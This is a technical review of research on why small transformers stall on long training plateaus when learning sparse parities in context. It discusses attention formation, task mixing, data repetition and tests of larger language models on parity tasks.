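An experiment by Bhattamishra and colleagues offers some evidence about which steps are difficult. They began each prompt with one of the teaching sequences described earlier, and transformers trained on sparse parities in this form reached perfect accuracy on the points that followed. These prompts make the first three steps unnecessary. The labels in the teaching sequence are all −1, so the model can ignore them and find the hidden subset from the positions of the −1s in the inputs. It then only has to apply the subset to the query, which it learned to do. The difficulty in ordinary prompts therefore probably lies in finding the subset, or in learning all the steps at once.

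### What do the near-zero gradients show?

If a partial solution gives no improvement, the gradients should contain little useful information during the plateau. Bhattamishra and colleagues reported a near-zero average gradient across the attention and feed-forward weights of a transformer stalled on parities of two bits out of ten. The average was further from zero for a transformer training on conjunctions, which it learned. They left the cause of the failure on parities as an open problem.

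This measurement fits the weak-signal explanation but isn't strong evidence for it, because gradients can be positive or negative, so their average can be near zero even if many are large. The average size of the gradients would have been more informative.

Small gradients wouldn't necessarily make training slow, because the Adam optimiser rescales each weight's gradient and can take normal-sized steps even when all gradients are tiny. But those steps are useful only if successive batches push a weight in the same direction. On the plateau, chance differences between batches may outweigh any consistent push towards using the examples. To check this, a researcher could compute a stalled model's gradient on many separate batches, without updating the weights, and compare each weight's average gradient with how much it varies between batches. If the average is small compared with the variation,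 training will mostly move the weight back and forth.

### Does attention form too slowly?

The weak-signal explanation isn't specific to any one part of the network, but Gopalani and Hu found that most of the delay in a simpler task came from attention.

Researchers trained a one-layer transformer with a single attention head to add neighbouring numbers. Each sequence contained 16 random numbers from 1 to 16, then a separator and 16 outputs. The first output was a copy of the first number, and each later output was the sum of two neighbouring numbers, modulo 17. The best attention pattern is obvious because each output depends on only one or two inputs.

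Gopalani and Hu could therefore measure how close the model was to the right pattern. Their attention progress measure is the share of total attention, in absolute value, that goes to the correct positions. It rose from near 0 to about 0.8 during training. Between steps 50 and 150 it increased noticeably while the loss barely fell, so the model was making progress that the loss curve didn't show. Like stalled parity models, the model had a partial solution during the plateau. It copied the first number correctly but got most of the sums wrong, often repeating the same output.

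To find out whether attention was causing the delay, they changed it directly:

| Change to training | Effect |
|---|---|
| Multiply attention at the correct positions by 10 from the start | Faster learning |
| Multiply it by 0.5 or 0.2 from the start | Much slower learning |
| Supply the final attention weights and embeddings, retrain the rest | Much faster learning, no significant plateau |
| Supply the final feed-forward network, retrain the rest | Plateau remains |
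| Supply the final embeddings, retrain the rest | Plateau remains |

The last three rows, which are the most informative, show that the feed-forward network can learn its part quickly once attention passes it the right numbers, but that a fully trained feed-forward network helps little without the right attention.

Most transformers use a softmax function to convert attention scores to proportions, and earlier research attributed similar delays to its small gradients. Gopalani and Hu left softmax out of their main experiments and still found a plateau, so softmax can't be the only cause. It may make the problem worse, because the plateau was longer when they put it back. They don't know why the right attention pattern takes so long to form.

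One step in the parity task resembles the addition task. To join inputs to labels, attention at each label's position has to focus on the position just before it, and this pattern is the same in every prompt. But once attention is right, the model only has to add two numbers in the addition task, whereas in the parity task it would still have to form the products, compare them across examples and apply the hidden pair. Supplying the right attention for the joining step might therefore shorten the parity plateau only slightly.

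### Long contexts and sparse patterns

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, published in June 2026, examines what makes an attention pattern slow to learn. In its fixed parity task, the input is a row of bits, and each output bit is the parity of a subset of them. The subset differs between output bits but stays the same throughout training. A one-layer transformer learned the output bits one at a time, and each sudden drop in loss came from learning one of them. For the output bit that the researchers examined closely, two attention heads focused on the relevant positions just as the loss on that bit fell.

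Parities of medium sparsity were the hardest to learn. With 8 input bits, the transformer could learn parities of any size. With 16, it struggled when about half the bits were relevant, and with 32, it learned almost nothing within 10,000 steps unless only one bit or all of them were relevant. This fits the number of possible patterns, which is largest when half the bits are relevant. There are 560 ways to pick 3 positions out of 16, 12,870 ways to pick 8, and about 601 million ways to pick 16 out of 32.

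Adding a bonus to the attention scores at the correct positions removed the plateau. With 8 relevant bits out of 16, an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while the model with the bonus learned the task in under 1,000.

A second task in the same paper is closer to in-context parity. It uses cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which a rule determines each cell's next colour from three neighbouring cells. Each sequence showed 16 successive rows produced by one of 256 rules, so the model had to infer the rule from the context, much as it must infer the hidden pair in a parity prompt. Longer rows led to longer plateaus, and with 512 cells per row the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the model received a bonus for attending to the right cells, the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length. The number of possible rules had little effect on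 the plateau in most settings.

The experiments kept the number of cells per batch constant, so those with longer rows also had fewer sequences in each batch. This alone could have slowed learning. But the bonus removed most of the plateau at every row length without adding any sequences, so having fewer sequences is unlikely to be the main cause.

These results suggest that long prompts might contribute to the parity plateau, but the length of Kim and colleagues' prompts, 240 vectors, doesn't by itself explain a stall of a million steps. The automaton sequences closest to that length have 16 cells per row, or 256 positions in total, and are near the easy end of the tested range.

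The same paper may help explain why larger transformers did no better in the Mamba comparison. On the fixed parity task, more attention heads consistently lowered the loss, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. More layers didn't help, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed to solve a task within 10,000 steps that a one-layer model solved. The larger transformers in the Mamba comparison had more layers and longer vectors, but every size had eight heads. It is hard to know whether more heads would have helped, because in-context parity also resembles the automaton task, where extra layers were useful.

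The researchers caution that their tasks involve attention patterns based on position, and that patterns based on content may behave differently. Parity probably needs both kinds, because joining a label to its input depends on position and comparing the query with earlier inputs depends on their content.

### Hidden progress in fixed parity

Before these attention experiments, Barak and colleagues found that a network learning a fixed parity can improve while its loss stays flat. Their analysis shows that gradient descent steadily strengthens the relevant weights long before the loss or the error changes, rather than searching at random for the right subset.

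With two relevant bits, the label is the product of those bits. The gradient for one of a neuron's input weights depends on the average of the label times that input bit, over the inputs that activate the neuron. If the input bit is relevant, it cancels out of the label and leaves only the other relevant bit. If it is irrelevant, the result is a product of three bits. Neurons usually correlate more strongly with single bits than with products of three, so the relevant weights have larger gradients. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap.

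For a neuron that has equal weights on ten bits and is active when their sum is positive, the calculated average is 0.123 for a relevant bit and −0.014 for an irrelevant one, a ninefold difference in size. The relevant weights therefore begin to separate from the others immediately, although the network's answers stay close to guesses for a long time.

This mechanism doesn't carry over directly to in-context parity, because the hidden pair changes with every prompt. Each position is relevant in only a fifth of the prompts. For the same neuron, the average gradient over all prompts is about 0.014 for each of the ten positions. Equal gradients can only help the network learn a function that treats all positions alike, such as the majority vote.

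Barak and colleagues' result is a reason to look for hidden progress during the in-context plateau, but it doesn't show that there is any. Any such progress would have to be in the parts of the model that work the same way for every hidden pair, such as the attention that joins inputs to labels. A run that never leaves the plateau might be making no progress at all.

### Which explanations have been tested on in-context parity?

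Direct tests have shown that ordinary transformers can learn the task under other training conditions, which rules out incapacity as the explanation. There is less evidence that a weak training signal causes the stall. For in-context parity itself, the evidence is limited to Bhattamishra and colleagues' results on average gradients and their success with teaching sequences, and neither experiment was designed to test this explanation.

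Most of the evidence for the slow-attention explanation comes from other tasks. Nobody seems to have published an attention progress measure for a transformer stalled on in-context parity, or tried to shorten that plateau by strengthening the right attention. The hybrid with a Mamba block provides indirect support, since the block may perform part of attention's function.

One experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that learning to connect inputs to labels is not the main obstacle. They first trained a model on a retrieval task. Each prompt lists keys made of +1s and −1s, with a value of +1 or −1 after each key. The query repeats one of the keys, and the model has to give the matching value. A model that can do this has presumably learned to connect an input with the label that follows it. If learning this were the main obstacle, the earlier training should have shortened the plateaus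 when they next trained the model on Boolean tasks such as parity, but it didn't shorten them significantly.

The result is less decisive than it looks, because retrieval needs an exact match between the query and a key. A parity query exactly matches one of 119 random inputs only 11% of the time, so a model may have to relearn much of how it uses attention for the new task. The threshold for escape could also hide some improvement, because a model that used its retrieval skill to copy labels from similar inputs might still count as stalled.

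## What shortens the plateau?

Training the model on other in-context tasks at the same time shortens the plateau more than any other change that leaves the architecture and the parity prompts alone. When Kim and colleagues trained a transformer only on parities of two bits out of ten, it was still on the plateau after a million steps. With one other task added, it left the plateau after 26,500 steps on average, and with five others, after 2,300.

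### Mixing in other tasks

The experiment used six tasks with ten-number inputs. Two were sparse parities, one with two relevant bits and one with three. The others were linear regression, sparse linear regression (only three of the ten inputs matter), quadratic regression, and LeakyReLU regression (a linear function whose negative outputs are halved). Kim and colleagues trained the same transformer on combinations of these tasks, with three random seeds for each. The table gives average escape times in thousands of steps.

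| Tasks trained together | Mixtures per entry | Parity (10, 2) | Parity (10, 3) | Linear | Sparse linear | Quadratic | LeakyReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | > 1,000 | > 1,000 | 35.6 | 33.8 | 17.1 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 5 | 26.5 | 60.3 | 13.8 | 17.5 | 9.9 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 10 | 6.6 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 10 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
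| 6 | 1 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Each parity can be paired with five other tasks, so its entry for two tasks averages 15 runs across five mixtures. Its entry for six tasks comes from three runs on a single mixture.

The tasks share the 64 prompts in each step, so the model trained on the six-task mixture had received only about 24,500 prompts with a hidden pair when it left the plateau. The model trained on pairs alone was still on the plateau after 64 million. More parity data therefore can't be the reason for the improvement.

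The speed-up also persists when the tasks get unequal shares. Kim and colleagues trained on five of the tasks (all but LeakyReLU regression), with half of the prompts from one task and an eighth from each of the others. The model escaped the plateau on two-bit parity after 2,400 steps and on three-bit parity after 3,000. They don't identify the task with the larger share, but at least one of the two parity tasks had only eight prompts per step.

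### Is it variety, or an easier task first?

When the model trains on all six tasks together, the three that are linear or nearly linear escape the plateau first, at 1,900 steps. Two-bit parity and quadratic regression, which both depend on products of two inputs, follow at 2,300 and 2,400, and three-bit parity is last, at 3,200. This order may mean that the model learns an easy task first and then builds on it to learn the harder ones. If so, including one sufficiently easy task would matter more than variety.

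The easiest tasks are the best test of this idea because they have no easier task to build on. In the main table they gain a great deal from mixing, which favours variety as the explanation. Linear regression, for example, takes 35,600 steps alone and 1,900 in the full mixture. But the table for uneven mixtures lists its own single-task times, which are only 2,800 steps for linear regression and 2,300 for sparse linear regression. Both take 2,000 in the mixture. On these figures the easy tasks gain little from mixing, and learning an easy task first could explain most of the benefit, including the drop from 10,200 steps to 2,400 for quadratic regression.

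Kim and colleagues don't explain why the two tables disagree. The disagreement doesn't change the main result for parity, since both tables show that it stalls when trained alone and escapes the plateau within a few thousand steps when trained in a mixture. But the disagreement makes it hard to say how much of the speedup comes from variety.

A mixture of just the two parities would be informative because neither is easy. Each parity entry for two tasks averages five mixtures, including this one, but Kim and colleagues don't list it separately. If they had counted a run that never escaped the plateau as a million steps, one such run in 15 would have raised the average to at least 66,700, which is above both entries. So either the model escaped with every seed when trained on the two parities together, or the averages leave out stalled runs.

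### Do the tasks share a structure?

Kim and colleagues explain this by proposing that each task consists of a part common to all the tasks and a part specific to that task. They suggest that the common part is what takes so long to learn, and that a model learns it more easily when it trains on several tasks at once.

To test the first half of this, they trained a model on one task, saved it just as it escaped the plateau, and continued training it on a different task. The saved models came from linear regression (at step 19,000), quadratic regression (12,000) and sparse linear regression (7,000). None came from parity, because models trained on parity alone never escaped the plateau. Models that started from these checkpoints left the plateau on the new task sooner than models that started from random weights. They also finished learning sooner, though less consistently.

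The evidence is weaker for regression than for parity. Kim and colleagues divide each new escape time by the average single-task time in the main table, which is 33,800 steps for sparse linear regression. But the sparse-regression checkpoint came from a model that escaped at step 7,000 when trained from random weights. Another run as lucky as that one would get a ratio of 0.21 without any help from earlier training. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for parity, where no single-task run escaped in a million steps. The parity result also shows that having learned a regression task beforehand is enough to help, so the tasks don't have to be trained simultaneously.

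Kim and colleagues rely on a toy model with no prompts and no attention for the claim that variety makes a common part easier to learn. The target has 15 or 30 outputs, each a weighted sum of the same 10 or 20 hidden features of a 150-number input. The outputs' weights scatter around one common centre in the single-task version, while each output has its own centre in the multi-task version. A two-layer network trained to reproduce all the outputs had a much shorter plateau in the multi-task version at every size they tried.

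Separate centres may help because they double the signal for the features that are hardest to detect. With ten features, about 55% of the outputs' total squared weight in the single-task version lies along the direction of the common centre, which leaves about 5% for each of the other nine directions. With separate centres, each direction gets about 10%. Several tasks might plausibly help in the same way, but the toy model does not show that regression and parity are related like this.

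### What the shared part might be

An obvious candidate is the induction head, a circuit that language models use to continue repeated text. One attention head marks each position with the token that came before it. A later head then finds a position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token at that position. If "Lovelace" followed "Ada" earlier in a text, the circuit predicts "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". Olsson and colleagues, whose work Kim and colleagues discuss, had argued that induction heads form at the moment models leave their plateau.

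The retrieval task described earlier, in which the query repeats a key from the prompt and the answer is that key's value, requires this circuit. Each key has four stored values and a prompt uses one of them at random, so memorising the pairs is not enough. The model took 105,000 steps to escape the plateau on the version with keys of +1s and −1s, and 50,000 on the version with normally distributed numbers. Starting from these checkpoints did not significantly shorten the plateaus on the other tasks. An induction head is therefore unlikely to be all of the structure the tasks share, and Kim and colleagues doubt whether their tasks need one.

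They do not identify the real shared structure. One possibility is a procedure that weights each example's label by some function of the example's similarity to the query, then adds up the weighted labels. For linear regression with normally distributed inputs, the weight can be the similarity m itself, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The method sketched earlier for two-bit parity uses m² − 10, and the corresponding weight for three bits is m³ − 28m. Quadratic regression also needs m². A model that had learned the linear version would already join labels to inputs, compare inputs with the query and add up the weighted labels, so it would only have to change the weighting to solve parity.

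This would fit the order in which the six tasks escape the plateau, from linear to quadratic to cubic. It would also explain why retrieval doesn't help, since an induction head uses only a single matching example. But this is a guess based on the form of the tasks. Testing it would require checking whether the same attention heads serve regression and parity as a model escapes the plateau.

### A task that helps but isn't helped

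Mixing tasks doesn't always help every task in the mix. Kim and colleagues also tried RegBench, in which each prompt contains strings produced by a randomly generated automaton, a simple machine whose current state determines which symbols can come next. The model has to infer enough of the automaton's rules to predict the symbols. Training on RegBench and quadratic regression together shortened the plateau for quadratic regression but not for RegBench.

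The two tasks had separate input layers because their formats differ, so the help must have come through the layers they shared. The shared-structure hypothesis is consistent with the asymmetry if RegBench's plateau comes mostly from something specific to RegBench. But this makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because whether a task shares the difficult part is then inferred from whether it was helped. Without an independent description of the shared part, nobody can predict which tasks will help parity. Kim and colleagues describe the benefit of mixing as a general tendency, not a law.

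### A theory for linear regression

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains the speed-up mathematically in a much simpler setting. The model has a single layer of linear attention, which is attention without the softmax. It uses only one summary of the examples, the average of each label times its input. The prompts are linear regression problems, and a "task" is a set of directions in which a rule's weight vector can point.

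Suppose two tasks each have eight possible directions and share four of them, so together they cover 12. Kwon and colleagues compare a model trained on an equal mixture of the two tasks with one trained on a single task that covers all 12 directions evenly.

The model has an adjustable strength λᵢ for each direction and one overall gain v. Starting from very small values, they change according to

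τ dλᵢ/dt = σᵢ (1 − vλᵢ²) vλᵢ,

where τ is a time constant and σᵢ measures how much the rules vary along direction i. Learning in that direction is complete when vλᵢ² = 1. Early on, each strength grows in proportion to itself and to v, both of which are tiny, and this produces the plateau.

In the mixture, shared directions appear in every prompt and the others in only half of them, so σᵢ is twice as large for the shared ones. Their strengths grow first, which increases v. Once v is large, the strengths of the remaining directions grow quickly. If the starting strength is α, learning the shared directions takes time proportional to 1/α, while learning the rest takes time proportional only to log(1/α). Kwon and colleagues saw the same order in a small GPT-2 trained on a mixture of ordinary linear regression and a sparse version that used five of the ten inputs. The loss fell first on the sparse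 problems, which involve only the shared inputs, and shortly afterwards on the full problems.

For very small α, the ratio of the mixture's main growth time to the broad task's is approximately

(1 + κ) / (1 + √κ),

where κ is the share of all the directions that belongs to both tasks. The ratio is below 1 whenever the tasks overlap partially. Its lowest value is 0.83, at κ ≈ 0.17, so mixing two tasks saves at most about 17% of the time. The derivation for the mixture also assumes a particular relation between the two groups of strengths, instead of solving the equations exactly.

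A saving of 17% is far too small to account for Kim and colleagues' results, where a single partner cut the average time for linear regression by 61% and brought parity from over a million steps to 26,500. There is also a more basic mismatch. Kim and colleagues compare a mixture with each of its component tasks trained alone, not with a broader task. Kwon and colleagues' formulas allow that comparison too. In the example with 12 directions, the relative growth times are:

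| Training data | Main growth time (relative units) |
|---|---|
| One broad task with all 12 directions | 3.46 |
| Mixture of two tasks with 8 directions each | 2.93 |
| One of those two tasks alone | 2.83 |

The mixture is faster than the broad task but slightly slower than either of its parts. The same formulas give this ordering for any amount of partial overlap. Adding the second task leaves the signal in the shared directions unchanged and halves it in the first task's other directions. The theory therefore explains why structured variety can be better than unstructured variety, but not why a task should be easier to learn alongside others than alone. Kwon and colleagues reproduce this second effect only in experiments, with a GPT-2 trained on linear, sparse linear and LeakyReLU regression.

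The model in the theory can't learn parity. With a hidden pair, the label times any single input bit averages to zero, so the only summary the model takes from the examples is sampling noise. The same is true of quadratic regression. The equations could apply to parity if the model received the 45 products of two bits as its input, because a parity of two bits is a linear function of those products. But forming the products is one of the steps a transformer has to learn during the plateau.

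Kwon and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on nonlinear functions, but those experiments measure generalisation, not plateau length. Each prompt used a random multiple of one of three basic functions. These were either cosines or Hermite polynomials, a standard polynomial family. The trained model also predicted unseen combinations of the three functions. A model trained on multiples of only one function did worse the more the test functions differed from that function.

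Shared structure can speed up training, and it can also reduce the number of examples a trained model needs in its prompt. Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, trained one transformer on all quadratic polynomials of five variables, a family with 21 dimensions, and another on a hidden two-dimensional part of that family. On problems from the hidden part, with four examples per prompt, the first model had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the second 0.08. This second benefit matters little for small sparse parity tasks, because their prompts already contain far more examples than a learner needs.

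### Prompts that reward partial progress

Another way to avoid the plateau is to change the prompts so that a partial solution already improves the predictions. Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers learned sparse parities with teaching sequences, which have this property because each special example marks one of the hidden positions.

By calculation, a model that used only the first special example could reach 63.7% accuracy, compared with 55.5% with no examples and 57.2% with one ordinary example. Using both special examples gives 100%, so training can improve the model in two large steps.

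It is doubtful whether such a model has learned the ordinary task. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers trained on conjunctions with teaching sequences did poorly on prompts without them. Those trained on ordinary prompts got no special benefit from a teaching sequence and still needed more examples. A model trained on an equal mixture of both kinds of prompt handled each nearly optimally.

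The reported comparisons cover only conjunctions, which transformers learn easily anyway. Testing the mixed version on parity would be more interesting. If half of the prompts had teaching sequences, the model would soon learn to apply a known pair to a query and would then only have to learn to find the pair. If it escaped the plateau on the ordinary prompts, that would show that a simplified version of parity can play the same role as a regression task. If it still stalled on them, finding the pair would be the main obstacle.

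The running products that Abedsoltan and colleagues included in each example give partial credit in a different way. The first running product is the value of one hidden bit, which a model can begin to predict by multiplying three numbers: the example's first running product, one of the example's input bits, and the query's bit at the same position. With ten positions, the calculated average correlation between this product and the right answer is 1/10. If the examples include only the final label, the model has to multiply five numbers to get a correlation of 1/45.

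Abedsoltan and colleagues also checked that the model identified the positions one at a time. They trained a linear classifier to read the hidden position for each step from the model's last attention layer. With three relevant bits, the classifier was right 91% to 100% of the time, depending on the step and the number of input bits. Their results show that intermediate steps make the task learnable, but not how long any remaining plateau lasts, because they report final accuracies and not escape times.

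### Can repeating data help?

Varied tasks may speed up training, but *Sometimes less is more* found that varied examples slowed it in transformers learning a fixed parity. About half of the input bits were relevant, so these parities were not sparse. Each model had 10,000 training steps with batches of 256 examples.

The best training set contained 8,000 examples, each used about 320 times. With that set, the model reliably learned parities on inputs of up to 16 bits, while a model trained on fresh examples at every step failed at 12 bits and above. Small feedforward networks did not benefit from repeated examples and generally improved with more data.

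The fixed number of steps partly explains the slowdown, because a larger set gets fewer passes. The study then increased the number of steps in proportion to the size of the set. With this change, the model solved larger problems when trained on larger sets, and with 18-bit inputs it reached perfect test accuracy on both 80,000 and 240,000 examples. But some of the slowdown remained. With 22-bit inputs, the model reached 90.4% training accuracy on 24,000 examples and only 77.1% on 240,000, despite ten times as many steps. Test accuracy was still higher with the larger set, at 70.2% compared with 59.7%. Starting with a tenth of the data and switching to the full set later also helped, and the best schedule kept the small set for 90% of training.

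The study suggests that more diverse data makes the gradient noisier, which slows attention in finding the relevant bits, but it did not measure the gradients to check this. It builds on work on repetition by Liu and colleagues, who attribute similar speed-ups to sampling biases in small datasets. Chance patterns in a small dataset stay the same from one pass to the next, so they push the weights in a consistent direction, whereas in fresh data they cancel out.

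This is compatible with the benefit of mixing tasks, because the two findings concern different kinds of variety. More examples of a fixed parity only add instances of the same difficult rule, whereas a regression task can make parity easier to learn if it trains parts of the network that parity also needs. Kim and colleagues also avoid repetition in their comparison, since their single-task and mixed runs both draw fresh prompts at every step. Repeating examples and mixing tasks may both speed up training by making successive weight updates more similar.

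Repetition might also shorten the in-context plateau, but in this task a model that saw the same prompts repeatedly could memorise their answers instead of learning to use the examples. Restricting the hidden pairs at the start of training would be safer. If only five non-overlapping pairs were possible, the product of five numbers that links an example to the query would have a correlation of 1/5 with the answer, instead of 1/45. The accuracy floor, which the model can reach while ignoring the examples, would also rise, from 55.5% to 68.8%. The experimenter would have to add the other pairs gradually and check at each stage that accuracy stayed above the new floor.

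## Do such plateaus appear with natural language and in larger models?

Small transformers also stall on tasks made of words. In large language models, performance on at least one in-context skill has stayed flat for a long stretch of ordinary pre-training (learning to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection) before improving. But nobody seems to have compared performance during such a stretch with an accuracy floor. Whether a trained language model can infer a parity from its prompt is a separate question, because a model can acquire that skill with or without a plateau in training.

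### Tasks made of words

*Breaking through the Learning Plateaus of In-context Learning in Transformer* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a task called word selection. Each example lists four words, then repeats one of them, as in "river candle seven glass → seven". The repeated word is at the same position in every example of a prompt, but the position can change between prompts. After five examples, the model must pick the right word from a new list.

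Kim and colleagues reran the task with a 12-layer GPT-2, trained from scratch on prompts built from 5,245 common tokens. The plateau lasted more than 180,000 steps when they trained the model only on selection from four words, but 3,200 steps when they mixed in selection from two words. Mixing in a task about word lengths also shortened the plateau. The answer in that task is either the total number of letters in four words or the last digit of that total, and the examples show which.

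Two-word selection is an easier version of the same task, so its effect doesn't show that variety matters more than having something easy to learn first. The word-length task is better evidence for variety because it doesn't involve picking a word. Training on either task beforehand also shortened the plateau, just as training on regression first shortened it for parity.

The accuracy floor for this task is 25%, because the words are random and a predictor that ignores the examples can only pick one of the query's four words. The lowest possible loss for such a predictor is log 4, or about 1.4 nats, compared with 8.6 for a model that gives every word in the vocabulary the same probability. A model that learned to limit its guesses to those four words would show a large drop in loss, whereas the corresponding drop for parity is almost invisible. Kim and colleagues describe the length of the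 plateau but don't compare the loss there with log 4, so it isn't certain that their stalled model was at the floor.

Word selection also helps narrow down the causes of plateaus. A single example reveals the position, so a model that uses just one can score 100%, whereas in parity, perfect use of one example adds less than two percentage points to the floor. Training can therefore stall even when a single example is very informative, perhaps because the model still has to find the answer's position in the example and copy the word at the same position in the query.

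Fu and colleagues also shortened the plateau by adding a second training goal, which was to identify the word at each of the four positions from the model's internal state. They argue that training does little to improve how a stalled model represents its inputs, because the model can't yet use the examples to determine which part of the input matters. In a similar task with images, adding the goal of naming the image's properties helped a lot, while adding the goal of naming the relevant property helped only slightly.

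This remedy may not help much with small parities. Fu and colleagues also tried it on a task where the label is the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs, and it made a significant difference only with more than about 30 inputs. A ten-bit parity input is much easier to represent than an input of that size.

Word lists have no grammar and their meaning is irrelevant, so they are not natural language in the usual sense. Fu and colleagues also trained a six-layer GPT-2 on prompts made of short film reviews, where the labels for positive, negative and neutral reviews could change between prompts. When they replaced half of the training prompts with easier ones, whose labels always had the same meaning, results were worse for about the first 30 passes through the data but better after about 35.

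### Ordinary pre-training

Pythia is a family of open language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. Fu and colleagues tested a Pythia model that they list as having 13 billion parameters, using copies saved every 10,000 training steps. Each test used 400 word-selection prompts with four examples each. The model's accuracy hardly improved at first and then rose quickly, even though it was trained on ordinary text rather than word-selection prompts.

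The flat part of the curve would resemble the parity plateau only if its level were 25%, the accuracy expected from picking one of the query's four words at random. Copying a random word from anywhere in the prompt would give about 4%. Fu and colleagues don't compare the curve with either value.

The total training loss may also fall smoothly while the curve for one skill is flat, because a model can keep improving at spelling, grammar and facts even if its word selection stays the same. In the parity experiments, the model has only one task to learn, so the loss stalls when the model stops improving at that task.

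While the loss was stuck, Gopalani and Hu's small transformers repeated outputs and developed nearly parallel internal vectors at different positions. Gopalani and Hu looked for the same signs of a plateau in copies of Pythia language models saved early in training, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used 100 school science questions as prompts and let each model generate eight tokens (words or pieces of words).

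They measured how closely the vectors behind those tokens aligned, with 1 meaning that they point in exactly the same direction. Before training, the average similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65. Within a few training steps it rose above 0.9 in all the models, and many of the outputs were just one token repeated, such as a line break. In another open model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest copy available, and about 0.43 at step 600.

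These signs accompany plateaus in small models, but they aren't measurements of a plateau. Gopalani and Hu used the questions only to prompt the models and didn't compare the models' accuracy or loss with what a predictor could achieve without context.

A simple explanation is that the models had so far learned little more than how common each token is. Such a model would make the same prediction everywhere, so its internal vectors would be similar, and it would repeat the most common token if it always output the most probable one. The vectors were also nearly parallel when the models sampled tokens according to their probabilities, which fits this explanation. A model that had learned only token frequencies would ignore its input, whereas a transformer stalled on parity makes full use of the query.

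The timing also suggests that this early phase differs from the word-selection plateau. OLMo-2 had largely left the early phase by step 600, while Fu and colleagues tested Pythia at intervals of 10,000 steps. If the two model families develop at similar speeds, the internal vectors stopped being nearly parallel long before word selection improved.

### Can a finished language model infer a parity?

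In 2023, Bhattamishra and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B labelled strings of 5, 7 or 15 bits and asked for the label of a new one. The prompt ended with "Label:", so the models had to answer without first reasoning in writing. On conjunctions and majority functions of up to seven bits, all three did at least as well as nearest neighbour, which copies the label of the most similar example. GPT-4 did slightly better than nearest neighbour even with 15 bits.

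On parity, the models did better than guessing and about as well as nearest neighbour. This is weaker evidence than it seems. The hidden subset could have any size, and for that class a different input gives no information about the query's label, however similar it is. Exactly half of all subsets give the two inputs the same label. Nearest neighbour can therefore succeed only when the query itself has already appeared among the examples. With short inputs this happens often, as the following calculations show for uniformly random inputs:

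| Input bits | Examples | Chance that the query is among them (%) | Accuracy from copying repeats (%) | Accuracy floor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 76 | 88 | 51.6 |
| 7 | 45 | 30 | 65 | 50.4 |
| 15 | 95 | 0.3 | 50.1 | 50.0 |

A language model could thus do well on five-bit parities just by looking up repeated inputs in its examples, without inferring the rule.

Another experiment by Bhattamishra and colleagues shows that pre-training on text produces a mechanism for this kind of copying. They froze a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and trained only new input and output layers. The model learned to imitate the nearest-neighbour algorithm almost perfectly, and they found eight to ten attention heads that focused on the label of the most similar earlier input. A frozen transformer with random weights did little better than chance.

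A finished language model also has to distinguish the parity from many other kinds of rule, unless the prompt excludes them, whereas the small transformers are trained only on the 45 parities. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) found that when a simple and a more complex Boolean rule both fit the examples, GPT-4's answers followed the simple one. Ten examples may be enough to identify a pair among 45 but still fit other rules that a language model is more likely to follow.

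More recent tests mostly use other rules. In *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B, an open model with no additional training to follow instructions. They used 100 rules that turn one eight-bit string into another, for example by reversing it or flipping every bit. The model had to produce the output string without written reasoning. With 64 examples, it got the whole string right 30.0% of the time.

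Written reasoning changes the task considerably because it lets a model test one pair at a time. A model that answers directly has to find the hidden pair in a single pass through its layers for each output token, as the small transformers do. Checking every pair against ten random examples, and dropping each pair once it fails, takes about 100 easy multiplications on average.

Results for models that reason in writing are mixed. *InductionBench* (2025) tests whether models can infer simple string transformations from input-output pairs, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini struggled with them. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) compared eight models on tasks with hidden rules, and those that reasoned first did worse than those that didn't. The second paper attributes this partly to errors that enter at each step of the reasoning. Both papers date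 from the first half of 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models.

Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant test of parity in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*. They gave a language model labelled examples and asked it to propose short programs that might have produced the labels. They then ran each program and kept the one with the fewest errors on examples set aside for checking. From 200 labelled examples, this procedure often recovered the exact rule on a range of tasks, including variants of parity. Ordinary in-context learning didn't generalise reliably as the inputs got longer.

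This shows that a language model can suggest the right kind of rule from examples without changing its weights. But the whole procedure does more than in-context learning, because an external program selects the answer. Nobody seems to have published scores for the leading models of 2026 on parities of two bits out of ten. A high score from a model that can run code would be weak evidence of what it can do in a single pass, because a few lines of code are enough to check all 45 pairs.

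### A floor for natural text

Calculating the exact floor for parity requires knowing every rule, how often each one occurs and how the queries are drawn. Nobody knows these for natural text. Often it isn't even clear where the examples end and the query begins, since an earlier paragraph can reveal the topic, the author's style and the answer itself.

Chance level is a poor substitute for a control with shuffled examples. In Breslow and colleagues' experiment, a random eight-bit string is right once in 256 times, or 0.4%. But a model can score well by repeating common answers, because some rules always give the same output and others give only two different outputs. Breslow and colleagues therefore also tested the model with the example outputs shuffled among the inputs, and it still scored 16.1%. Its unshuffled score was 30.0%, so only the difference of 13.9 percentage points is evidence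 that it used the pairing of inputs and outputs.

Shuffling is a practical baseline for natural text because it preserves the format, the inputs and the frequency of each answer. Leaving out the examples would be less fair, since the model might fail only because nothing in the prompt shows what form the answer should take.

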